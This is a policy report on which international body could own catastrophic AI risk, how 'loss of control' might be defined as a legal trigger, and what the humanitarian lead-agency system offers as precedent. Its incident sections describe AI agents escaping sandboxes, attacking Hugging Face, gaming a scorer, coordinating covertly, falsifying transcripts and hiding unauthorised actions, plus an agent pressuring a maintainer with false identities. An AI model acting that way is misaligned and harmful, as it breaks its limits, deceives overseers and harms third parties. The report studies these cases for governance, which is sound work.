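# Assigning catastrophic AI risk to an existing or narrowly mandated international body

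## What it means for an international body to own a risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large, cross-border or irreversible harm from artificial intelligence. Such harm could come from misuse, for instance if someone used a model to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Most concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build and people in almost every country use. Several international bodies study these models, discuss them or write standards for them, but as of early December 2026 none is responsible for detecting an AI catastrophe, declaring it and organising the response.

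During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 9 November, governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris conceding that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks" (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a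 regulation. It would give countries a structure for building their own safety infrastructure, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Paris signatories are right that nobody can manage all the risks alone, but sharing them doesn't settle who must act first, or who must explain the failure if nobody does.

A risk owner is the body that must act on a risk and is accountable if nobody does. The term comes from corporate risk management, where it means the person or unit with the authority to manage a risk and accountability for it. An international body gets its authority from its mandate, the tasks and powers that states have formally given it. Without a mandate that covers a risk, its staff may see a disaster coming but have no right to demand information about it, let alone direct anyone.

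### Six functions

To own a risk, an international body must perform six functions. Most have counterparts in existing emergency regimes, so they can be described concretely.

1. The owner receives reports. States, companies and researchers need one known address for a serious incident, and preferably a duty to use it. For nuclear accidents, states agreed such a procedure in the Convention on Early Notification of 1986. For AI, as the Atlantic Council complained in an essay on the UN's Geneva talks of July 2026, organisations report incidents "inconsistently, if at all". The Paris signatories promised better early warning, including of possible losses of control. On a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation they agreed only to study the idea, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

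2. The owner verifies the reports. A report may be false or incomplete, and the party with the best evidence often has a reason to play the event down. Checking it takes experts and a right to see the evidence. With AI that mostly means model access, the permission and technical means to test a developer's model, including before release or with safeguards switched off.

3. The owner declares an emergency. Someone must have the authority to announce that an event has crossed a threshold, so that other people's duties start to run. The World Health Organization (WHO) does this when it declares a "public health emergency of international concern". Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies, listed that procedure as a promising example that writers on AI had not yet taken up.

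4. The owner coordinates the response. It settles who does what, and everyone else knows whom to call. Guidance in the archive of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, gives this as one reason for naming lead agencies in humanitarian aid: the official in charge of a crisis gets a "first point of call" in each sector.

5. The owner fills gaps as a last resort. A provider of last resort is a lead body that must fill a critical gap itself when no one else does, within stated limits. The limits matter as much as the duty. Under the IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of ‘Provider of Last Resort’*, which a committee of UN agencies and other aid organisations endorsed in 2008, the duty depends on access, security and money. If donors do not pay, the lead agency does not have to deliver the service, but it must keep working to raise the funds. In AI the gaps are not hard to find. Gill, citing the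 World Development Report 2026, told reporters that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries six.

6. The owner answers for failure. This requires a named superior and some measure of performance. In a humanitarian cluster, a group of organisations working in one sector such as food or shelter, the lead agency answers to the UN's coordinator in the country and to its Emergency Relief Coordinator, as well as to national authorities and affected people. Global Nutrition Cluster (2015) gives the yardsticks: needs met, results against the response plan, and respect for national and humanitarian law. This is accountability up a reporting line and to the public. Liability in court is a separate matter, which policy makers in Paris promised to clarify for large-scale harm.

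A body can perform several of these functions and still decline to own the risk. For example, the international Red Cross federation (IFRC) took on commitments to coordinate emergency shelter, but under the IASC guidance it has not agreed to be provider of last resort and is not accountable to any part of the UN system. It promises to do its utmost. That may be good enough for shelter after an earthquake, because many other organisations can put up tents. The same promise would be weaker for a task that only a few institutes have the staff and access to perform.

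### Studying, discussing and setting standards

Most proposals for international AI bodies are not about owning a risk. Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by what the body would do: build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate policy and regulation, enforce standards or restrictions, stabilise and respond to emergencies, run joint research, or distribute benefits and access. They wrote before states had set up most of today's AI bodies, but their classification still works.

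A body for scientific consensus studies a risk. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members describe their work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Such a panel can fulfil its mandate, warn of a danger in time, and have no further duty when governments ignore the warning. It also depends on others for evidence. Bak-Coleman and others, cited by Maas and Villalobos, expect data restrictions to make digital technology much harder to study than climate.

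Forums such as the G7 and G20 exist for discussion. They can produce agreement, which can change behaviour even when it is not binding. According to Maas and Villalobos, a broad forum tends to be slow and to settle on the weakest terms that all its members will accept, while a narrow one leaves out states whose absence may wreck the result. The Paris Call drew a related complaint within a day. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth.

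Setting standards comes closer to owning a risk, since standards specify in advance what people should do. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, for instance, maintains food-safety standards that countries recognise although nobody can enforce them. A standard for testing AI models would greatly help the body that owns the risk, especially with verification, but it would not oblige anyone to act when a model fails the test.

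The emergency-response model comes closest to ownership, but it is among the least developed. Maas and Villalobos found few proposals of this kind. One was Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board, meant to keep the peace between states during rapid AI-driven change. Maas and Villalobos also raised an objection that any risk owner has to answer. A body that responds to disasters acts only after someone has deployed the dangerous system, and countermeasures against a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might be too difficult or too slow. This seems right for the worst cases, and it is a reason to have an owner that receives reports of near misses and can declare an emergency early. It is a weaker reason to have no owner at all, since misuse and smaller losses of control would still need a coordinated response.

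### The central agency, and the case for something smaller

A central AI agency would be a new intergovernmental organisation with its own treaty, staff and budget, and with authority over AI development. Its usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution that Norway and Finland proposed in September 2026 to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Maas and Villalobos record a proposal by Altman and others for an agency that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Miotti went further and proposed an international organisation that would run the world's only advanced AI facility.

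The most common reason for wanting less than this is the time it would take. States founded the IAEA in 1957. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against proliferation only with the treaty of 1968, and got stronger verification powers in 1997. Maas and Villalobos doubt that AI development leaves forty years for such gradual additions. Drexel and Depp, among the critics they cite, think states would find such intense oversight prohibitively difficult to negotiate even if it worked technically. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objects to the whole approach. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years and companies carry on in the meantime. He would rather governments enforced existing laws.

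Others prefer a smaller arrangement for reasons of design or diplomacy. The Atlantic Council wants a federated network of institutes with shared methods, modeled on the internet, which also has no single authority. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that countries could strengthen their national approaches without a one-size-fits-all model, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

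There is a serious argument against using an existing body. Maas and Villalobos focused on new institutions because these might suit the novelty, stakes and technical features of advanced AI better than old ones. Guterres himself said in Bridgetown that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power to a few companies and people, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Using an existing body saves the years it would take to found a new one, but that body may lack the engineers and the standing with AI companies that the work needs. How much each point matters depends largely on how soon one expects the risk to need an owner.

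### Three legal routes

States that want an owner without a central agency have three main ways to get one.

States can name a lead body, an existing organisation that becomes first responsible for a problem that several organisations work on. They can do this through a resolution of the UN General Assembly, which needs a majority of the members voting, or two thirds on important questions. If the chosen body is a specialised agency such as the WHO, its own governing body must also accept the task, because the General Assembly cannot give it orders. The agencies can also choose a lead among themselves. In humanitarian aid, the lead gets its mandate from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), as Logistics Cluster's *Humanitarian Response Architecture* explains, and no parliament has to ratify anything. Naming a lead body commits the organisations that accepted the arrangement, but it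 creates no legal duty for states to report, pay or admit inspectors. A General Assembly resolution is generally only a recommendation to them.

Naming a lead usually takes between several months and a couple of years. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states agreed to have a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly passed the resolution creating it about eleven months later. Once the arrangement is in place, using it can be very fast. According to training slides from the Delhi Disaster Management Authority, the Emergency Relief Coordinator gives the global lead agencies 24 hours to respond before activating a cluster in a country.

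The treaty route adds a protocol to a framework convention. The convention sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detail to later instruments such as protocols, which are separate treaties attached to it. States negotiate the protocol's text, and each then decides whether to ratify it, which in many countries involves a vote in parliament. The protocol enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Under international law it binds only the states that ratify it, so a country with large AI companies can stay outside. Whitfield has proposed a UN framework convention for AI, with a first protocol of enforceable rules.

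How long a protocol takes varies widely. States adopted the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, two years after its parent convention, and it entered into force in 1989. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came five years after its convention and took more than seven years to enter into force. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has protocols on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under it in 2014 and still had no binding treaty twelve years later, when Goldberg discussed the latest setback with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation on the podcast *Global Dispatches*. These examples vary too much to support a confident average, and Maas and Villalobos listed the record of framework conventions among the questions that still need research.

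Members of an informal network can act more quickly by rewriting its terms of reference, the document that sets out the group's purpose, membership, tasks and working methods. Only the members need to agree, normally by consensus, although a government institute will ask its ministry first. They could do it in months, or at a single meeting if the ministries have prepared it. The result is a political commitment, so a member can ignore it or leave the network, and no institute can commit to anything its domestic mandate does not allow. Informal arrangements sometimes become formal institutions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade took nearly half a century to grow into the World Trade Organization, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith have suggested a similar path for AI.

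The faster routes have less legal force. States could combine routes, for example by starting with new terms of reference while they negotiate a protocol.

### The candidates

Four existing institutions could plausibly take on some of the work:

- The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, to which the parties could add a protocol on catastrophic risk.
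- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or the Network, links AI safety institutes, the government-backed technical bodies that test advanced models.
- The UN Panel, in full the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts and held its second meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).
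- The Global Dialogue is the UN's intergovernmental meeting on AI governance, which first took place in Geneva in July 2026.

Before these, the report covers two precedents, humanitarian aid and public health, where states have already given organisations duties of this kind. It assesses each case by which of the six functions the body performs now and which it could perform under a mandate that states might realistically give it.

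## Defining loss of control so that it can trigger a duty

An international body can declare an emergency only if it knows what counts as one. Researchers and lawmakers have written many definitions of loss of control, but most are meant to help scientists decide which scenarios belong to the subject. A legal duty needs a more precise definition, because if a company must report within 24 hours, someone has to be able to tell when the 24 hours began.

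A definition that triggers a duty therefore needs an observable threshold, so that a person with the records can check whether an event crossed it. It must also name who decides, because a company and a government may read the same records differently, and say when deadlines start. The phrase "humans can no longer steer the system" is clear enough to organise a research field, but a company's lawyer would ask which humans, how much steering, for how long, and who decides. Under the International Health Regulations, states answer a short set of questions to determine whether they must report an outbreak, but they have agreed on nothing similar for AI.

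Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found none that officials could readily act on. They worry that officials may raise the alarm over events that fall well short of losing control, or miss the early signs of a real case. The definition in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal could easily cause false alarms. Under it, a system has already escaped control if it "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which would include many ordinary faults in AI products.

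### What the main definitions count

The definition "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" comes from a September 2026 brief on AI agents by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). A lapse of a few hours can meet this definition, even if nobody is hurt. A near miss counts if it shows that people's control was unreliable, though an attempt that safeguards blocked would suggest that it was reliable. The definition fits slow, cumulative loss of control poorly, because it refers to one autonomous system and a society may come to depend on thousands of modest ones. "Reliably" is the weak word for legal purposes, because the Panel set no failure rate or period and didn't say who would judge.

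The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a much stricter test. Its 2025 wording, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), is that general-purpose systems run "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by an international group of scientists, had the same condition in its 2025 edition. Both wordings exclude cases in which people recover control, and so every near miss. The International AI Safety Report does recognise slow loss as a separate, "passive" kind, in which people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight. The UK Parliament's House of Lords Library traces this to pressure on organisations to automate more than they can properly oversee.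 The strict test is a poor trigger because a report would be of little use by the time anyone could confirm that no path back existed.

Stix and colleagues replaced the single line with three degrees of loss of control. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic impact as a proxy for both. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events.

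That is closer to an observable threshold than the other research definitions are, although Stix and colleagues warn that none of their boundaries is exact. The scale has two drawbacks for an owner. Damage takes weeks or months to add up, so the degree of an event may be unknown while it is still happening. A near miss that caused no damage also has no obvious place on the scale. Stix and colleagues exclude the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is so uncertain.

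The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as the risk that people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off. It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The loss need not be permanent. Companies that sign the Code must assess and mitigate this risk in advance, so a near miss matters as evidence for the assessment. Gradual loss of control across society is harder to cover, since each company assesses its own models. A separate duty to report serious incidents depends on their consequences. Companies have between two and 15 days to report, depending on whether the incident involves, for example, critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach or a death.

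California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a working trigger. Loss of control is one of its "critical safety incidents", but only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the law does not define "loss of control". Another clause covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The deception clause can cover a near miss because it doesn't require harm, but the law does not address gradual loss of control.

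The same law defines catastrophic risk numerically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A court could apply this definition, but it is too narrow for an international owner because it leaves out irreversible or cross-border harm that no single incident explains. Casualty figures may help decide when an owner gets exceptional powers, but they are a poor test for when it should get its first report, because the report is meant to prevent the casualties.

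In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a seventh definition, in voluntary practices on "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that these are significant actions that highly capable agents take without direction from an operator or an adversary, and that breach the limits on their task or human oversight. An action can qualify without doing harm. "Significant" is open to argument, but an investigator can compare what an agent did with what its operator had authorised, which is much easier than deciding whether humanity is still in control.

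### The Hugging Face incident

From May to July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested AI agents on hacking tasks. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Agents got around the network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

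Around 30 to 40 per cent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, according to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the outside investigation that the agents developed a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get this past a scorer. They had wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they reached their answers. The investigators concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

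According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports these figures. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions against its systems. Some agents ended their own runs to produce information for the others, while a minority declined to take part and called the attack unethical.

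Agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its side on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an AI-driven attack had breached it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish.

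Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) then report on an outside investigation that involved a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that this was not a root-cause investigation. METR thinks a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries, but none of these American bodies has an international mandate.

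### What each definition would have triggered

The table applies the definitions to these facts. The EU and California entries are interpretations of the rules that no court has confirmed.

| Definition | Would it have triggered a duty? | When? | On whose evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel, September 2026 | No duty attaches, though the wording arguably fits: OpenAI did not constrain the agents for days | From 11 July at the latest; the Panel published its assessment on 21 September | Both companies' disclosures and the METR investigation |
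| International AI Safety Report, 2025 wording | No: there was a path to regaining control | Never | OpenAI's account of how it contained the agents |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 wording | No, for the same reason | Never | The same account |
| Stix and colleagues' degrees | No duty attaches; probably a Deviation | After someone had estimated the damage | Both companies' figures for their losses |
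| EU Code of Practice | Not through the definition of loss of control; probably through the rule on cybersecurity breaches | Within five days of OpenAI learning that its models were involved, so by about 26 July | OpenAI's logs |
| California's SB 53 | Not through the loss-of-control clause, as there were no known injuries; possibly through the deception clause | Within 15 days of discovery, so by about 3 August | OpenAI's logs and its own reading of the law |
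| US "control incident", October 2026 | The description fits, but the practices are voluntary and came three months later | On detection, 19 July | OpenAI's logs |

None of these definitions of loss of control would by itself have obliged anyone to report the incident. The EU rule that probably applies is about cybersecurity, and OpenAI could dispute whether it covers the incident, because one of the two models was an unreleased prototype. In California, a duty to report would depend largely on whether the agents' deception "demonstrates" a higher catastrophic risk, which the developer judges first. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins wrote that OpenAI was under no legal compulsion to disclose the incident. That is accurate for most of the world, but it may be too strong for California.

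The evidence column shows that Hugging Face went public three days before OpenAI noticed anything on its own side, yet the duties in the table fall on developers. The victim of an incident should also be able to trigger the deadline, because otherwise the developer with the worst monitoring gets the latest deadline.

The choice of definition also explains why experts seem to contradict each other. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, because agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. John Thickstun of Cornell, in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, said that AI has not become so capable that humans can no longer control it. Both can be right, because Russell's usage is close to the UN Panel's definition and Thickstun's is close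 to that of the International AI Safety Report.

The definitions diverge further on smaller incidents. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking exercise with internet access and some safeguards switched off. Agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. In one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. The institute found no resulting harm. A risk owner would want to hear about this incident, and it fits the US description of a control incident well, but the stricter scientific definitions and California's injury test exclude it.

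OpenAI disclosed a weaker warning sign in November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Before the next case, someone should settle questions such as whether unexecuted code is an "action".

### Engineering failure or misaligned goals

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that making AI safe is an engineering problem, much like making jet engines reliable. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a similar case about the Hugging Face incident. When asked whether developers had lost control of their models, he said that "engineers can make mistakes sometimes" (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*).

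In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, calls it a category error to attribute recklessness to an agent. She argues that software has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests its developers chose, so deceptive behaviour is evidence about the developer's precautions. She would respond with testing obligations, duties to report incidents, and liability. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who concentrate on what the model did and neglect what managers decided may end up making the company's defence for it.

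The UN Panel conceded much of this, describing neglected cybersecurity basics as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. According to passages of the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. Engineers know how to improve each of these.

The Panel says better engineering of the usual kind may not be enough, because greater competence reduces errors caused by ignorance or chance but can make things worse when a system is misaligned. The Panel calls a system misaligned when its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, and it classed the incident as a case of this. According to Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), the Panel noted that agents had identified actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning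 but nevertheless carried them out and tried to hide them. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, added that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals.

The written reasoning is more informative than a bare activity log, but it needs careful handling because 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined were falsified. The falsified transcripts themselves support the claim of concealment, but they don't show where the behaviour came from. Social Europe argues that the agents were carrying out the task they had been given and formed no goals of their own. It also reports that training had reinforced the hacking and coordination, so that agents rebuilt their channels after OpenAI had wiped them. This fits the Panel's concern about training methods and Dignum's view that the developer is responsible for what its training produces.

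The dispute matters a great deal for prevention but less for a trigger. The proposal in Eurasia Review sets a practical test for military operations, which requires that accountable people be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. Applying the test does not require a finding about the machine's intentions. Dignum and the Panel could disagree about the cause of the July attack and still agree that OpenAI had failed this test by 11 July.

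### How far loss of control can be measured

A trigger could also depend on test results, so that a duty starts before anything goes wrong. The declaration that Norway and Finland led in September, adopted by 22 countries, describes a future institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). This works only if someone can measure the relevant capabilities well enough to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

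Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how well 19 studies measured properties that could help a system escape control. The eight properties included strategic deception, self-preservation, autonomous replication and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). For each study, three of the researchers independently rated whether the test measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the property's full range, and produced results that would carry over to real use. They settled differences by majority vote.

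They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and they pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, partly because such knowledge is hard to distinguish from memorised text in tests. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use.

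The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents of July 2026. It also excludes passive loss of control. Its sample probably overrepresents striking positive results, because null results attract less attention, yet the evidence was still weak. Some evidence may always be missing, because a responsible laboratory can't release a dangerous system to find out what it would do in the real world. The Hugging Face incident accidentally provided a little of this real-world evidence, but neither it nor the British runs can give a failure rate for the products people use.

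A test score could therefore justify closer inspection or stricter safeguards, but it isn't yet precise enough to trigger an international emergency on its own. Events will have to be the main trigger, yet Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe cases after deployment, or to recover from them. This strengthens the case for collecting reports of near misses, as does the Panel's observation that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

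A test for loss of control would need to specify whose control it measures. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it is always relative to somebody and to a level. In July, Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers and OpenAI lost control of its test runs and part of its own computing cluster, but the US government and most of the public did not lose control of anything. By this definition, people have been losing varying degrees of control for a long time. That may be true, but an emergency desk that had to respond to every such loss would be responding constantly. A legal text could name the developer or operator that authorised the system as the party whose control matters.

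Event-based triggers don't work for a gradual loss of control. If hospitals, banks and ministries each hand over a few more decisions to AI systems every year, there is no single event to report. A body assigned this risk could usefully require periodic reviews instead, for example of which critical services can still run if operators switch their AI systems off.

### Misuse and the limits of an owner's remit

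In loss of control, nobody responsible for the system directed what it did, whereas a misused system may be under perfect control. Some cases combine the two. An attacker can use hidden instructions to take control of an agent from its operator, which the US practices treat as an adversary's act. Someone could also deliberately build a system that is hard to control, which the House of Lords Library classes as intentional loss of control.

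The distinction between loss of control and misuse is sound, but it often can't be drawn at the start of an incident. For at least five days in July, the public knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face but did not know whose they were or whether a human had sent them. If the duty to report had covered only loss of control, Hugging Face would have had to find out whether a human was behind the attack before it could report it. An owner should therefore receive reports of both kinds and sort them afterwards. The technical work also overlaps, since autonomous replication and persuasion matter for misuse as well as loss of control.

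A narrower remit makes sense for the response. Police forces, intelligence services and health authorities already deal with criminals, hostile states and biological attacks, and they will not readily share their evidence with an international AI body. In a misuse case, an owner could verify the technical facts and pass the case to the relevant authority. There is usually no equivalent authority for loss of control, so an owner could add most there, and all six functions should apply.

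Such a remit could have two thresholds. A developer or victim would have to report any significant action by a highly capable AI system outside its authorised limits, unless it already knew that a person had directed the system. Each would have a deadline that ran from when it detected the action. The owner could declare an emergency only if the responsible people could not stop the system in the time available, or if serious effects were spreading to other countries. Under these rules, Hugging Face would have had to report by about 16 July and OpenAI by about 20 July. The owner would probably not have declared an emergency, because the attack was over before either company announced it.

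## Lead agencies and providers of last resort in humanitarian aid

Until 2005, humanitarian aid had a gap much like the one that now exists for AI. UNHCR was responsible for protecting refugees, who flee across a border, but no agency had to look after internally displaced people, who flee within their own country. *Orphans of Conflict* (Steinberg, 2005) put the number of internally displaced people at 25 million and noted that their governments were often unable or unwilling to help them.

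Jan Egeland, then the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, commissioned an independent review after the Darfur crisis and the Indian Ocean tsunami. He wrote in *Towards a stronger humanitarian response system* that the needs of displaced people were often the first "to fall between the cracks". Four consultants carried out the review, published as *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005), using questionnaires, interviews, seminars and earlier evaluations. Of the agencies that responded, 68 per cent claimed to provide protection, broadly meaning keeping people safe from violence and upholding their legal rights. Few had full-time protection staff, apart from those with a formal protection mandate, such as UNHCR, UNICEF and the International Committee of the Red Cross. About 60 per cent reported emergency capacity in water and sanitation, but only 40 per cent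 took part in such work. In camp management, the consultants found no clear sense of ownership, and charities ended up with responsibilities beyond their competence.

These percentages are rough. The consultants conceded that they had covered charities and the Red Cross incompletely and had learned the views of affected people only secondhand. Still, they found the same gap between claimed and actual capacity in several sectors, and agencies sometimes contradicted their own questionnaire answers when describing their staffing problems.

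The agencies shared responsibility for displaced people under an arrangement called the "collaborative approach". Adinolfi and colleagues concluded that it depended on goodwill and consensus, and that its major weakness was the lack of operational accountability and leadership. The Paris Call leaves AI risk in roughly this position. The consultants recommended naming a lead organisation for each sector, although a version of this idea that UNHCR applied in the mid-1990s had won little support. They thought a lead organisation would succeed only if it had transparent terms of reference and strong obligations to consult its partners and account to them, including for money.

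### How the cluster approach works

The agencies moved quickly after the review came out in August 2005. In September, the heads of the organisations in the Inter-Agency Standing Committee agreed to name global leads, and they settled the list in December.

IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006) lists lead agencies for nine areas. UNICEF led nutrition and water, the WHO led health, the World Food Programme (WFP) led logistics, and the UN Development Programme led early recovery. UNHCR led protection, as well as shelter and camps for people displaced by conflict, while the IFRC and the International Organization for Migration covered shelter and camps in natural disasters. Three UN bodies shared emergency telecommunications. The IASC used the new system only where leadership was missing or weak, so it created no new clusters for food,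 agriculture or refugees, which each had a clear lead already.

Before any disaster, a global lead sets standards, trains people, maintains rosters of staff who can deploy at short notice, and keeps stockpiles. In March 2006, the Committee appealed for $39 million to build this capacity, and planned for the agencies to pay for it through their normal fundraising after a second appeal.

When a major emergency begins, the UN's Humanitarian Coordinator in the country consults the organisations there and proposes lead agencies, if possible within 24 hours. The Emergency Relief Coordinator then consults the global leads, makes sure everyone agrees, and announces the decision. The country lead need not be the global lead, since another agency may have more people in the country. A charity can also act as the focal point in a region where the lead has no presence. According to Nutrition Cluster's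 *Roles and Responsibilities* (2015), a national government that can lead a sector itself does so and is accountable for the quality of the response.

The country lead organises the assessment of needs, identifies gaps, agrees a plan with its partners, monitors the work and helps raise money. It doesn't have to deliver all the aid itself. It is accountable to the Humanitarian Coordinator for adequate coordination, preparation and planning. It cannot answer for how every organisation in the sector performs, because under the IASC guidance those organisations are accountable to the lead only if they have specifically agreed to be. The International Committee of the Red Cross stayed out of the clusters.

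If a lead agency performs badly, the Humanitarian Coordinator consults it and can propose alternative arrangements, which may mean replacing it. This sanction is mild. The agency could lose the role and some prestige, but the guidance doesn't provide for fines or for compensation to the people it failed.

### A duty with three conditions

In its 2006 guidance on the last-resort duty, the Committee wrote that a lead whose partners had not responded to its call "may need to commit itself to filling the gap", depending on the urgency. In its 2008 guidance, the Committee made the duty firmer, writing that the lead "must be ready to ensure the provision of services", still subject to access, security and funding. If fighting or a closed border stops the lead, it must keep pressing for access and explain the constraints to those concerned.

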